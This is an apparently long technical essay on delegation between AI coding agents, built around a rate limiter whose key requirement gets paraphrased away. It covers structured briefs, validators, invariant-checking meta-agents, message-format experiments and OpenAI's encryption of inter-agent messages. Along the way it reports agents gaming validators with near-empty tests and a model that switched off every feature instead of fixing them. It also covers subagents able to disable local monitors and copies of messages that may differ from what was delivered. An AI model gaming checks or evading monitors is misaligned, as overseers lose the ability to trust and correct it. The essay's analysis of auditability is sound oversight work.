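goal:       Write shared storage for the rate limiter's counters.

user_constraints (word for word)
  U1  "limit each API key to 100 requests a minute"
      source: user's request
  U2  "keep the existing error format unchanged"
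      source: user's request

facts
  F1  The service runs on several servers.
      source: deploy.yaml, line 12

assumptions (added by the sender)
  A1  Counts restart at the beginning of each minute.
      source: /root/limiter

files_in_scope
  counters.py   create
  limiter.py    read only

acceptance_tests
  T1  Two keys used from one address have separate counts.
      checks: U1
  T2  One key used from two addresses has a single count.
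      checks: U1
  --  Not applicable: the storage sends no error messages.
      checks: U2

open_questions
  Q1  Does a refused request count towards the limit?
      for: user
```

The most important field is `user_constraints`. The harness should copy its contents from the request so that the helper gets the same words as the orchestrator. With U1 in its context, the helper would have little reason to count by IP address.

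The form separates facts from assumptions because the two look alike in prose. The user never said when the count should restart, so A1 records the limiter subagent's choice as an assumption, which the helper can question. If the limiter subagent had decided that a client was an IP address, that decision would be listed as an assumption too.

Every fact comes with its source in the repository, and every assumption comes with the name of the agent that made it. An auditor who doubts F1 can open the file at line 12 instead of searching through transcripts. If the harness also logs every message, a program can go through the forms for a whole task and list each point where a constraint disappeared or an assumption was relabeled as a fact.

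U2 has little to do with storage, but the limiter subagent still has to list it and say why no test applies. Without the entry, a reader couldn't tell whether the sender had considered the constraint and set it aside or had forgotten it.

### What a validator can and cannot catch

Before delivery, the validator compares the form with records that the harness already keeps.

| Fault in the form | How the validator detects it |
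|---|---|
| U1 is missing | The harness has U1 on its list of constraints for this task |
| U1 reads "limit each client to 100 requests a minute" | The quotation doesn't match the user's request |
| No test refers to U1 | Every constraint needs a test or a stated reason for having none |
| Another subagent is already editing `counters.py` | The file appears in the scope of an active task |
| F1 cites a file that doesn't exist | The repository has no file of that name |

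When a check fails, the harness returns the form to the sender with the name of the faulty field, so the sender can correct it and resend the form. The original brief, which had no constraints, would have failed at once.

These checks work only if the initial list of constraints is correct. If the orchestrator writes the list and overlooks the error format, every later form can omit U2 and still pass. The harness can avoid this by copying the whole request into every brief when the request is short. If it is long, the user could confirm the list before work begins.

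A field with the right format but the wrong meaning is harder to catch. Suppose the form had only the original 101-request test instead of T1 and T2. The validator would accept that test because it refers to a real constraint and the harness can run it, even though a limiter that counts by address would pass it.

The same applies to a goal that asks for "one counter per client" directly above a correct copy of U1. The helper now has both phrases and may notice that they differ, which is an improvement, but the validator won't detect the difference. It can confirm that `deploy.yaml` has a line 12, but not that the line supports F1.

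An empty list of assumptions can also mean either that the sender made none or that it failed to recognize one. The limiter subagent repeated the orchestrator's phrase, so it might well have written "none".

Validation can also encourage box-ticking. An agent whose form is rejected for lacking a test can satisfy the rule by adding one that checks almost nothing. The log should therefore keep rejected forms as well as delivered ones, because a test added only after a rejection deserves a closer look. A completed form can also give a human reviewer more confidence than its contents justify.

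### Checking proposed changes against shared rules

A validator that checks one message at a time can miss conflicts between agents. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One plans to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they cost $105,000, so agents that know only their own plans can each follow the rules and still overspend.

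Sterling's proposed architecture, Agentic Redux, lets subagents propose changes to the shared state but not make them. Each subagent has access to only the part of the state that it needs. Its proposals go to a "meta-agent", which has access to the whole state and is the only component that can change it. The meta-agent computes the state that would result from each proposal and checks it against a list of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as "total spending is at most $100,000". It does this without using a language model, despite being called an agent.

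If every invariant would hold, the meta-agent makes the change. Otherwise it rejects the proposal or, if the rules allow, passes it to a person. In the budget example, it could approve the $45,000 purchase and then refuse the $60,000 one, because it would check the second proposal against a budget that already included the first.

The meta-agent writes exactly one log entry for each decision. The entry for a refusal includes the invariant the change would have broken. Nothing in the design can alter or delete an entry, so an auditor can read the decisions in order without reconstructing them from conversations. Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold after every change the meta-agent makes, whatever the subagents propose. A person handling an escalated case may override an invariant but must record the decision in the same format.

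Sterling built the system for medical billing and for disclosing security flaws. In the billing case, Arizona's public health insurance allows some patients three detailed drug tests in 90 days. If a simpler test then finds opioids, the limit becomes one detailed test a week. A billing agent that hasn't received the new result could approve a second test that week, which the insurer won't cover. The meta-agent has the result and can stop the claim.

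Coding agents can have the same problem. Suppose the limiter subagent renames a function while the test subagent adds a call to it under the old name. Each change works with the code its subagent started from, but the code breaks when the two are combined. A meta-agent that requires the whole test suite to pass would accept whichever change came first and reject the other.

The guarantee depends on the invariants being right, and Sterling acknowledges that the system will enforce a badly written one. For example, "No client may make more than 100 requests a minute" would preserve the ambiguity that caused the original trouble, and the log would show decisions that correctly applied a faulty rule. In medical billing, a regulator has already written the rules, but in a coding task someone has to derive them from a request in ordinary language, and a mistake at that stage affects every later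 decision.

### Experiments with structured and free-text messages

Two experiments from 2026 compared message formats directly. In *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026), each agent received a coded message that only one other agent could decode. Agents could write only to their neighbours in a network, so a message often had to pass through several others and back again. In one version, the agents used fixed message types for requesting a decoding, returning the result and forwarding a message. In the other, they could write messages in any form.

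Kostromin and colleagues tested eleven models with downloadable weights in networks of 25 agents. Free text produced a higher average success rate than typed messages did for seven models and a lower one for four. Some of the differences were large. With the agents in a chain, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 55% of the time with typed messages and 96% with free text. Gemma4-31B did worse with free text on a network of two linked groups, where its success rate fell from 100% to 83%.

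The effect on the number of messages was just as uneven. In the chain, where complete success takes at least 624 messages, GLM-5.2 sent 1,248 typed messages on average, 45% of them duplicates. With free text it sent 573 and had a slightly higher success rate. Qwen3.6-27B sent 549 typed messages but 1,156 in free text, and its success rate barely changed.

Typed messages made faults clearly easier to diagnose. A program could count every misrouted, dropped or duplicated message, and could detect when an agent had altered the coded text it was supposed to pass on. That last check is the same as comparing U1 with the user's request. A format may make a system easier to audit without making it more successful.

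The experiment had only three runs per setting. Its messages were also never ambiguous, since each coded text had one correct destination and one correct decoding. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could follow a known procedure, whereas the rate-limit error came from a word with two reasonable meanings.

Bai and Shi (2026) used more ordinary tasks in *MAS-PromptBench*. Their agents answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles and solved programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Bai and Shi tried three message formats: free text, prose under a few set headings, and fixed fields that mostly accepted values from a limited list. They then let two optimizers, GEPA and MIPRO, rewrite the agents' standing instructions using feedback from trial runs.

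| Message format | Average score before | After GEPA | After MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1% | 22.8% | 21.3% |
| Prose under set headings | 18.6% | 21.0% | 23.4% |
| Fixed fields | 17.9% | 22.1% | 24.1% |

With the original instructions, scores fell as messages became more structured. Fixed fields gained the most from better instructions, but they overtook free text only when MIPRO optimized the instructions. A team that adds a schema without changing its agents' instructions may therefore make its system worse.

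Most of the gain came from the Wikipedia questions. On the programming problems, free text averaged 15.5% and fixed fields 13.5% before the rewriting. Free text still led after rewriting with GEPA, 17.0% to 15.5%, but fixed fields led after rewriting with MIPRO, 16.5% to 15.5%. Bai and Shi suggest that the format matters less for code because tests decide whether the code is correct. Tests provide less assurance, however, when the agent that wrote them received the same vague brief as the agent that wrote the code.

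The fields in this experiment included status, confidence, evidence and next action. Neither experiment tested a field for the user's exact words, which would have been the most useful part of the form for the storage helper. On the evidence so far, structure alone doesn't reliably improve results, and the stronger reason to use it is that it can expose specific omissions.

### Information nobody foresaw

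The designer of a form has to decide in advance what agents will need to tell each other. Suppose the limiter subagent discovers that the company's own monitoring program calls the service 200 times a minute with a single key. Under the new limit, the service would refuse half of those calls and might appear to be down. The form has no obvious place for this finding, which is neither a user constraint nor an acceptance test. In a prose brief, the limiter subagent could have mentioned it.

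Kostromin and colleagues' results give this objection some support. On a network where every message passes through one central agent, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 1% of the time with typed messages and 48% with free text. They say such gains occur because one sentence in ordinary language can carry the whole routing instruction.

The usual answer is to put a free-text field beside the fixed ones. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated warehouse, describes such a format. Software writes a line with the sender's identity, position and current goal. A second line contains an observation drawn from the available evidence. The model then adds one short sentence, such as a plan or a request. Automatic checks reject messages with invented quantities or unsupported coordinates.

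For the rate-limit form, the extra field could look like this:

```
notes
  The monitoring program sends 200 requests a minute with one key.
  The new limit would block half of them.
  source: monitor.py, line 40
```

Free text can also bring back the original problem. An agent may put its whole brief under `notes` and fill in the other fields as briefly as the validator allows, or it may write a note that conflicts with U1, such as "treat each IP address as a client". The agents' standing instructions should make clear that notes can add to the user's constraints but not change them, although the validator can't enforce this.

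The developers can also use the notes to improve the form. If several briefs in a month mention keys that need a different limit, the developers can add a field for exceptions and have the validator check it.

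## The case for checking the code and sending fewer messages

Customers of the rate-limited service send requests to the finished code, which counts them either by key or by address, and never see the delegation messages. Some developers therefore argue that a company should spend its review time on the diff (the lines that changed), the tests and the build rather than on the agents' messages. A related argument is that the best way to avoid losing information in messages is to send fewer of them, by letting one agent keep the whole task in its context window.

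### Reviewing what ships

Coding agents already deliver their work in a form that suits this kind of review. *What Are Coding Agents?*, a guide from the makers of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, describes agents whose work on a ticket ends in a pull request that a person can review. The reviewer can run that code, whereas a message is only a claim about it. If a subagent reports that all tests pass, the quickest way to check is to run them.

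Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, works this way. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an interview, Yan describes asking Devin for a screenshot of each visual change and looking at that first. A rate limiter has no visual output to capture, and according to the interview, developers have invested little in similar tools for server-side code.

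Some failures are obvious to anyone who tries the product, even without reading the messages between agents. Willison (2026) quotes a game developer who asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. Everything stopped working because the model had switched off every feature, leaving a note to turn each one back on once the fixes were done.

### What a diff leaves out

The faulty part of the rate limiter might look like this in the pull request:

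```
+ def count_request(request):
+     client = request.remote_address
+     minute = int(time.time() // 60)
+     return counters.increment(f"{client}:{minute}")
```

A reviewer who compares this diff with the user's request can find the mistake in the second line, because the user wrote "API key" and the code uses the network address. The delegation messages don't help find it. But if the orchestrator described the change in the pull request as a limit "per client", the code matches that description, and a colleague who reads only the code and the description has no reason to object. Copying the user's words into every pull request would be an easy improvement.

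The third line restarts the count at the beginning of each minute, a choice that is easier to miss. A customer can therefore send 100 requests in the last second of one minute and 100 more in the first second of the next. The diff shows that the code allows this, but not whether the user, the limiter subagent or the helper chose it.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
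| What the limiter counts by | The diff |
| Whether the user asked for that | The diff, read beside the user's request |
| Whether the helper misread a clear brief or guessed from a vague one | The delegation message to the helper |
| Whether other subagents received the same vague wording | The delegation messages to those subagents |
| Whether an agent noticed that the company's monitoring program sends 200 requests a minute with one key | That agent's report |
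| Whether an agent tried the limiter on more than one server | The log of commands |

A diff can't show what an agent learned but didn't act on. Suppose the limiter subagent mentioned the monitoring program in its report, but the orchestrator left it out of its closing answer. The new limit will block half of that program's calls, yet no changed line refers to the program. A reviewer who already knows about the program may think of the problem, but anyone else would have to read the subagent's report to find out.

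### Tests that share the misreading

The test subagent also received the phrase "per client", and its test sends 101 requests with one key from one machine. That test runs every line of the function above, so a tool that measures test coverage would find nothing missing. Here is how it compares with two tests that treat a key and an address as different things:

| Test | Correct result | Limiter that counts by key | Limiter that counts by address |
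|---|---|---|---|
| One key, one address, 101 requests | Refuse 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Two keys, one address, 60 requests each | Refuse none | Passes | Fails, because it refuses 20 |
| One key, two addresses, 60 requests each | Refuse 20 | Passes | Fails, because it refuses none |

Writing more tests like the one in the top row wouldn't help. Fifty of them could pass for the same reason the first did, because the agent that wrote them didn't know the distinction mattered.

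An agent's own checks can be unreliable even when it has received no paraphrase. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents rebuild whole programs and scored the results with tests that the agents couldn't see. On hard tasks, a single agent stopped as soon as its own checks passed, while many of the hidden tests still failed. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent working alone to rebuild atlas, a database schema tool, stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests.

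That agent had no subagents, so messages between agents could not have caused the failures. This supports putting effort into testing, and so does the remedy. Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction telling the agent to try out the original program's whole interface before writing any code, record the exact outputs, and check each one before finishing. Its score on atlas rose to 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without the instruction.

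The extra checks had something reliable to compare against, because the agent could run the original program. The rate-limit task has such a standard for only one of its two requirements. An agent can check that the error format is unchanged by triggering an error in the old and new versions of the service and comparing the two. But the old version has no rate limit, so the only standard for the limit is the user's sentence, and a test can be only as accurate as the version of that sentence its author received.

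One solution is to have a separate agent write the tests from the user's request, without seeing the orchestrator's paraphrase or the limiter's code. The trade site Blockchain News, summarizing a guide from Anthropic, describes verification by a separate agent as consistently effective, partly because the verifier doesn't need to know how the work was done. The verifier's most common failure is to stop after one or two tests pass, so Anthropic recommends telling it to run the complete suite. In the example, the complete suite would pass too, so the verifier would have to write a new test that separates keys from addresses. It will probably do that only if its brief contains the words "API key", so independent testing still relies on one accurate message.

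### Cognition's argument for a single agent

With one agent, there would be no brief to get wrong. The agent would read "limit each API key" and write the limiter, storage, tests and documentation with those words still in its context window.

The best-known version of this argument is Cognition's June 2025 essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents", which has two principles. The first is to share the full context with every agent, including the complete record of what earlier agents read, asked and did. The second is to keep track of decisions, because almost every action involves unstated choices, and agents that can't see each other's choices will make conflicting ones. jxnl.co published Yan's explanation of both principles in September 2025.

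Yan's example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The main agent asks one subagent for the background and pipes and another for the bird. The first might produce scenery that resembles a Mario game, and the second might draw a bird that belongs in a different game. Both have done what the main agent asked, but the parts don't fit together.

Full context would have prevented the mistake in the rate limiter, since the helper would have had the user's request. Yan argues that full context isn't enough when agents work at the same time. Suppose the limiter subagent and the documentation subagent both read "100 requests a minute". The first restarts its count at the start of each minute, and the second documents a limit over any 60 seconds. Both readings are reasonable, and neither agent can see a choice the other hasn't made yet. Yan therefore prefers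 to run agents one after another, so that each can see what the previous one decided.

In the interview, Yan made an exception for subagents that only read, for example to search a repository, and said that the designers of Claude Code had carefully restricted theirs to such tasks. Claude Code's subagents can now also edit code. Even two read-only subagents can return conflicting findings, leaving the main agent to choose between them without having read the files.

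Yan also didn't rule out teams of agents for good. Working well with a colleague requires a sense of what they know and what they still need to be told, and Yan thought language models hadn't mastered this. The orchestrator's phrase "per client" seems to be an example, since it was clear only to an agent that could see the request. Models have improved since, and Schmid (2026) argues in *How Agents Manage Other Agents* that better planning and tool use have made it practical for agents to message each other directly, which was previously too fragile.

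### Anthropic's advice on folding subagents in

Anthropic sells products built around subagents, which makes its advice to use fewer of them somewhat more credible. In October 2026, its *Building agents* urged companies to consider merging subagents back into the main agent. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent with "skills" often did better work than a team of subagents or one agent with an enormous prompt, and it was often cheaper and faster. Skills are instructions that the agent loads when it needs them. Until then, only a short description of each skill takes up space in the context window.

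One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind its customer-facing agent and struggled to make them sound consistent. The handoffs also slowed replies. Another company compared its multi-agent system with a single agent and found the single agent roughly twice as fast.

Anthropic attributes some of these problems to agents losing details when they pass context to each other, and others to how companies organize the work. Each team tends to build its own subagent, so the system ends up mirroring the company's organization chart and nobody is responsible for the whole. Teams also write tests for their own parts, but those tests are a poor check on the combined result.

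The German news site KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's recommended steps. A company should start with about ten sample tasks with known correct results. It should then merge the subagents that wait for each other's results, use the same data or often run together, and check after each merger which individual tasks have changed. It should run every task several times, because in one of Anthropic's examples a new fault appeared in only one of two runs.

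By those criteria, the limiter subagent and its storage helper should be one agent. Merging them would remove the handoff to the helper, but the orchestrator would still paraphrase the user's request, so the merged agent would still start with "per client". To keep the user's wording, the orchestrator would have to write the limiter itself, which is probably the right choice for a task this small.

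Merging agents can also break things that worked. KIberblick describes a support agent that became faster after a merge but began answering a delivery date question itself when it should have checked with the shipping specialist. The handoff had been useful because it forced the system to look something up.

Anthropic would keep subagents in three situations:

- A single agent gets measurably worse because its context window is too full.
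- Several tasks can run in parallel, each with a fresh context window that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to choose the right tools, or its instructions contradict each other.

According to KIberblick, Anthropic advises companies that split the work to divide it by the context each part needs, not by subject. Independent lines of research and components with clean interfaces are good candidates. The limiter, tests and documentation all depend on the same facts about what the user wanted, even though they sound like separate jobs.

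This evidence comes mainly from customer service and other business systems, not from teams of coding agents. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and its article promotes the company's own migration kit. But results from ordinary coding tasks support the same conclusion. Lyu and colleagues found that subagents raised the hidden-test pass rate by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

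### How the argument changed at OpenHands

Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were recent models, makes a similar case from experience with OpenHands. Its example is CodeR, which has separate agents for planning a repair, reproducing the bug, finding the faulty files, editing them and verifying the result. The verifier can't search for the faulty files again to check its answer, because only another agent has the tools for that. The agent that finds the files may also pass on only a summary that leaves out something the editor needs. The developers also have to maintain five sets of instructions.

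Neubig's alternative was one capable model with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. OpenHands joined all the specialized instructions into one long prompt. Neubig acknowledged that this cost more and could distract the model, and suggested retrieving only the relevant instructions, much as skills do now. Neubig still favoured separate agents when one has access to privileged information or when they act for different people.

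Neubig has since co-written work that uses teams of agents for long projects. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, on OpenHands' own blog, Geng (2026) describes their system, CAID. A manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on which, then gives each engineer agent a separate working copy of the repository and a task in structured JSON. The engineers test and commit their code, and the manager merges it. CAID beat a single agent by 14.3 percentage points on building Python libraries and by 26.7 on reproducing research papers. Giving the single agent more steps didn't close the gap, because it repeated itself or broke working code. Geng advises developers to move to several agents sooner than they usually do.

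CAID uses several agents instead of one but still emphasizes code. Its agents coordinate through commits, merges and tests, never through free chat. This also helps an auditor, since Git records each piece of finished work as the manager receives it. Merges and tests can't catch a mistake that every agent shares, however. If the manager mistakenly writes "per client" in the JSON for all of its engineers, their code will merge cleanly and pass their tests.

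### When the task outgrows one context window

In March, Willison (2026) wrote that context windows usually max out at around 1,000,000 tokens and that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each step reaches 200,000 after 100 steps and 1,000,000 after 500, and building a large program can take many more steps than that.

A single agent can continue past that point if the harness replaces the older part of its conversation with a summary. But the summary is also a handoff, and it can lose details just as a brief to a subagent can. "Limit each API key to 100 requests a minute" could easily become "per-client limit done, documentation next". Cognition took this risk seriously enough to train a separate model to choose what the summary keeps, according to jxnl.co.

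A single agent usually has fewer of these handoffs. The rate-limit example has eight between its five agents, while one agent could finish the task without a summary. If a longer job produced 1,200,000 tokens and the harness summarized after every 200,000, the agent would go through about five summaries. The harness can also keep the user's request word for word outside the summary. An auditor needs the text from before and after each summary, but may overlook it because a single-agent trace appears to contain no messages.

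Keeping the full conversation isn't always best either. Lyu and colleagues had single agents work on three hard programs until they reached a time limit of up to 20 hours. Some agents resumed the same conversation each time they stopped, while others periodically handed the code to a new session with an empty conversation. The agents that used new sessions made faster early progress on all three programs, with both generations of model tested. In the long conversations, agents kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

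This counts against Cognition's advice to share the full history, at least for very long jobs. But those agents could always run the original program to recover anything they had forgotten. If a user mentions halfway through a conversation that the monitoring program must be exempt from the limit, a new session can't recover that requirement from the code unless an agent has already acted on it or written it down.

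### What would decide the matter

The useful measure is the share of real defects that a review of the messages finds and an equally long review of the diff and tests misses. Reading messages takes time that the reviewer could spend on more tests, so showing that the messages contain new information isn't enough.

Suppose a company's agents have produced 100 defects, and its normal code review finds 80. The company has two more hours to review each change, and it should spend them on whichever method would find more of the remaining 20. If reading the messages would reveal 3 and further testing would reveal 5, it should do more testing.

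A fair comparison would use defects that were found after release, because a researcher who plants defects will tend to plant the kinds that one method is good at finding. It would also count false alarms, since phrases like "per client" are common and usually harmless. And it would give the user's request to both groups of reviewers. Otherwise the group with the messages might find the IP-address error only because the log includes the request, which the company could easily have put in the pull request.

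The measure covers finding defects but not explaining them. After the office with forty keys complains, the developer knows that the code is wrong but still has to find out whether to change the orchestrator's briefs or the helper's model. A company could reasonably review only the code before each release and keep the messages to help explain defects like this one.

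## The case for messages that users cannot read

A company can save agents' messages for later review only if it receives them in readable form. Codex users lost part of that record in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI began to encrypt the text its agents send each other. Some researchers have agents exchange numbers from inside the models instead of text. In both cases, users have to judge the system mainly by its actions and output.

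### What OpenAI changed in Codex

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged a change to Codex with the title "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads". It applies to the text in `spawn_agent`, `send_message` and `followup_task`, the calls with which agents brief and write to each other. In the rate-limit example, the local record of the limiter subagent's brief would change like this:

```
before:  {"message": "Write shared storage for the rate limiter.
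                      Keep one counter per client..."}
after:   {"message": "<ciphertext>"}
```

*Codex Is Still Open Source, but You Can No Longer See What* (2026) explains how the encryption works. The calling agent's model runs on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI encrypts the brief before it reaches the developer's machine. Codex stores the ciphertext and sends it back unchanged when it starts the subagent. OpenAI then decrypts it with a key the developer never has and gives the plain text to the subagent's model.

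The subagent's commands, output, code changes and final result stay readable. The developer in the example could still see that the subagent counted requests by IP address, but not whether its brief contained "per client" or "per API key".

The encryption first appeared in version 0.138.0 on 8 June, according to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026). At first it affected only users of the newer of Codex's two multi-agent protocols. On 14 July, version 0.144.4 made that protocol the default for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Users of those models couldn't switch back with the normal setting, because Codex's built-in list of models overrode it (Vaughan, *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI merged another change that removed the task text from Codex's list of running agents.

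One user, Ignat Remizov (ignatremizov on GitHub), chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, had already reported the missing text as a fault on 13 June. In *Regression*, issue 28058 on Codex's GitHub page, Remizov asked OpenAI to save a readable copy of each message beside the encrypted one. Vaughan reports that an OpenAI contributor declined the request, answering that the protocol "remains under development". The issue was still open on 25 July.

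By November, OpenAI's documented design for developers who build their own agents included encryption. In OpenAI's Multi-agent guide, the example message from a subagent to the lead agent contains only ciphertext, so reports as well as briefs can be unreadable.

| Product and model | Text of delegation messages |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, from 14 July 2026 | Encrypted |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | Readable |
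| Codex with GPT-5.5, July 2026 | Encrypted for a time, then apparently readable again |
| Multi-agent with GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol or any GPT-5.6 model, November 2026 | Encrypted |
| Agents API, public beta since September 2026 | Readable or encrypted |

Multi-agent leaves some useful facts unencrypted. The developer's application can read the sender, the recipient, the task's name and `fork_turns`, which sets how much context the subagent inherits. If the limiter subagent had passed on its whole conversation, an auditor would at least know that the helper had seen more than the brief. Subagents' ordinary output is also readable and labeled with the agent's name. If a helper begins with "I'll keep one counter per client", that is a good hint about its instructions, though it may be paraphrasing them.

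Whether users can read the messages between agents is less predictable in the Agents API, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes as the Codex harness running on OpenAI's side. OpenAI's *Agents*, the technical reference, lists both plain text and encrypted content as possible formats for a subagent's task. According to the API's guide, the live stream of events includes text between agents only "when available" and isn't a full transcript. Developers can retrieve each subagent's saved history afterwards. Anyone who needs the tasks for an audit can run a small test first to check whether that history contains them.

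### Why a provider might hide the text

OpenAI gave no reason when it merged the change, and in July The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* could report only guesses. Many people in the Codex community suspected that OpenAI wanted to prevent distillation, training one model on another's output. A rival could run Codex on thousands of requests, save the briefs, and train its own orchestrator to split tasks the same way. If OpenAI has spent a lot of money teaching its models to delegate, it has an interest in keeping the briefs private.

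Encrypting the messages between agents gives only partial protection against rivals. A rival can still collect the user's request, the number and names of the subagents, everything the subagents did, and the final code. But it would have to guess the wording of the messages, which is what an orchestrator has to learn to write.

The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible reason. OpenAI already encrypts some of a model's intermediate state so that the user's machine can store it and send it back with the next request, and OpenAI needn't keep a plain-text copy. This explains why the brief would be stored on the user's machine better than it explains why the brief would be encrypted. The machine could store plain text just as easily, so encryption is needed only if OpenAI wants to stop someone there from reading or altering the brief.

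Preventing alteration is a real benefit. If a malicious program on the developer's computer could edit a stored brief, it could give the subagent new orders under the orchestrator's name. Encryption also limits the damage from a stolen log, since a brief may contain a working API key. But as Vaughan points out, it also prevents the company's security staff from checking whether the orchestrator passed a key to an agent that shouldn't have had it.

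The provider can still read messages that are hidden from users. OpenAI has to decrypt each brief before a model can read it, so it could run a monitor on the plain text at that point. A subagent with access to the local files could turn off a monitor on the developer's machine, but not one run by OpenAI. OpenAI could also compare suspicious messages across many customers.

OpenAI used a related argument in 2024, when it decided not to show users the raw reasoning of its o1 model. To keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, it wanted to avoid training the model to make it acceptable to readers, but it didn't want users to see the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage. The argument for monitoring could also apply to messages between agents, which might be franker if no customer reads them.

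But providers monitor for what they care about. OpenAI has good reason to search for attempts to steal data or attack other systems, but much less reason to tell a customer that an orchestrator replaced "API key" with "client". The comparison with reasoning also has a weakness. *Codex Is Still Open Source, but You Can No Longer See What* distinguishes text that helps one model think from text that directs another agent to act. If a subagent deletes the wrong file, the instruction it received is evidence of who was at fault, which a model's private reasoning often isn't.

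### Keeping a readable copy

Issue 28058 proposes a compromise in which Codex would keep delivering the encrypted message to the subagent but also save a readable copy in the local history and traces. Vaughan describes a working version that Remizov built. When the orchestrator starts a subagent, it fills in a second field, `task_message`, which Codex stores but doesn't deliver. Codex rejects the call if this field is empty. A setting lets the user choose encrypted messages alone, encrypted messages with a readable copy, or plain text throughout.

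The design limits each communication to a combined 8 KiB (8,192 bytes), or about 1,300 words of English, to keep the logs from growing too large. Ciphertext written as ordinary characters takes up at least a third more space than the original. If the limit covers both the original and its ciphertext, the brief itself could have only about 3,500 characters, or around 600 words. The storage helper's instructions would fit easily, but a brief that included a long error log would not.

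It is harder to show that the copy matches what the subagent received. The orchestrator writes the text twice, once for delivery and once for the record, and Codex can't compare the two because it can't read the delivered version. Suppose the orchestrator writes "one counter per API key" in the copy and "one counter per client" in the message. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since models often reword text. But an auditor who trusted the copy would blame the subagent for ignoring a clear instruction. Without a copy, the auditor would at least know that the cause of the mistake was uncertain.

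OpenAI could avoid this by making the copy itself, from the same text that it encrypts. The user would then have to trust OpenAI, but not the model, to copy the message accurately. OpenAI could also release the key for a single message when a customer disputes what an agent did. Codex stores the ciphertext that it sends back for delivery, so decrypting that ciphertext would show what the message contained. The encryption method would have to prevent one ciphertext from decrypting to different texts under different keys, which some common methods don't.

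AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends signing every message so that the receiving agent can verify who sent it and that nobody has changed it. If OpenAI signed the readable text together with the message's ID, an auditor could run the same check months later. Signing would also protect a brief from tampering without hiding it from the user.

Vaughan (2026) argues in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* that encrypted delivery and a readable copy serve separate purposes, so OpenAI could provide both. That is true if OpenAI mainly wants to protect messages from tampering. If it wants to keep rivals from collecting briefs, a plain-text copy on every user's disk would leave the briefs exposed. OpenAI could still keep the copies on its own servers and release them to business customers under contract. According to Vaughan, OpenAI has not disclosed whether its compliance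 service for large customers already stores them.

Developers can do a little auditing without OpenAI's help. A script that runs before each tool call can record the task's name and the time, but it receives the brief already encrypted. Developers can also use the project's instructions to have the orchestrator write a summary of each brief to a file before sending it, but the model may not write the summary, or the summary may differ from the message.

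The more reliable workaround is to run the agents as separate Codex sessions and have the developer's own program pass text between them. The first session's output is saved to a file, which the program uses to start the second session, so the developer has the exact text of each handoff. But the developer also has to build and maintain the coordination that Codex would otherwise provide, such as deciding which agents can run at the same time.

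### What the EU AI Act requires

Vaughan's articles present the encryption as a legal risk under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically for as long as they are in use. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor its performance after it goes on the market and while organizations use it.

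The Act requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Vaughan reads it more strictly, as a demand for "full traceability", with every input, output and decision point in the log. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Other articles set the minimum period for keeping logs, generally six months.

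Article 12 also covers only high-risk AI systems, which are fewer than the debate about Codex might suggest. They include systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness or assessing students, and AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Writing software isn't a listed use. Using Codex to write a medical device's firmware doesn't make Codex part of the device either, although Vaughan considers it straightforward to argue that this use makes a coding tool high-risk. Article 12 requires logs of the high-risk system in operation, so any duty on the manufacturer to document how it developed the software comes from other rules.

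Encrypted messages would be a more direct problem if the agents themselves did one of the listed jobs. Suppose a company uses the Agents API to build a system that ranks job applicants, with one subagent reading CVs and another comparing scores. Article 13 requires the system's instructions to explain, where relevant, how the organizations using it can collect, store and interpret its logs. The company would struggle to explain how to interpret a brief that only OpenAI can decrypt.

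The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Vaughan reports that negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 that moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Such an agreement changes the law only after it is formally adopted and published in the EU's Official Journal, so a company should take its deadline from the published text.

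### Agents that exchange internal states

Decrypting an encrypted message yields readable text. Researchers have also built systems in which one model passes its internal state directly to another, so there is no text to decrypt.

A model converts each token it reads into lists of numbers at every layer. It caches some of these, called keys and values, so that it can refer back to earlier tokens without processing them again. To send an ordinary message, the model has to turn its internal state into words, one token at a time, and the receiving model has to compute a new state from those words. Both steps take time, and a short message may leave out much of what the first model worked out.

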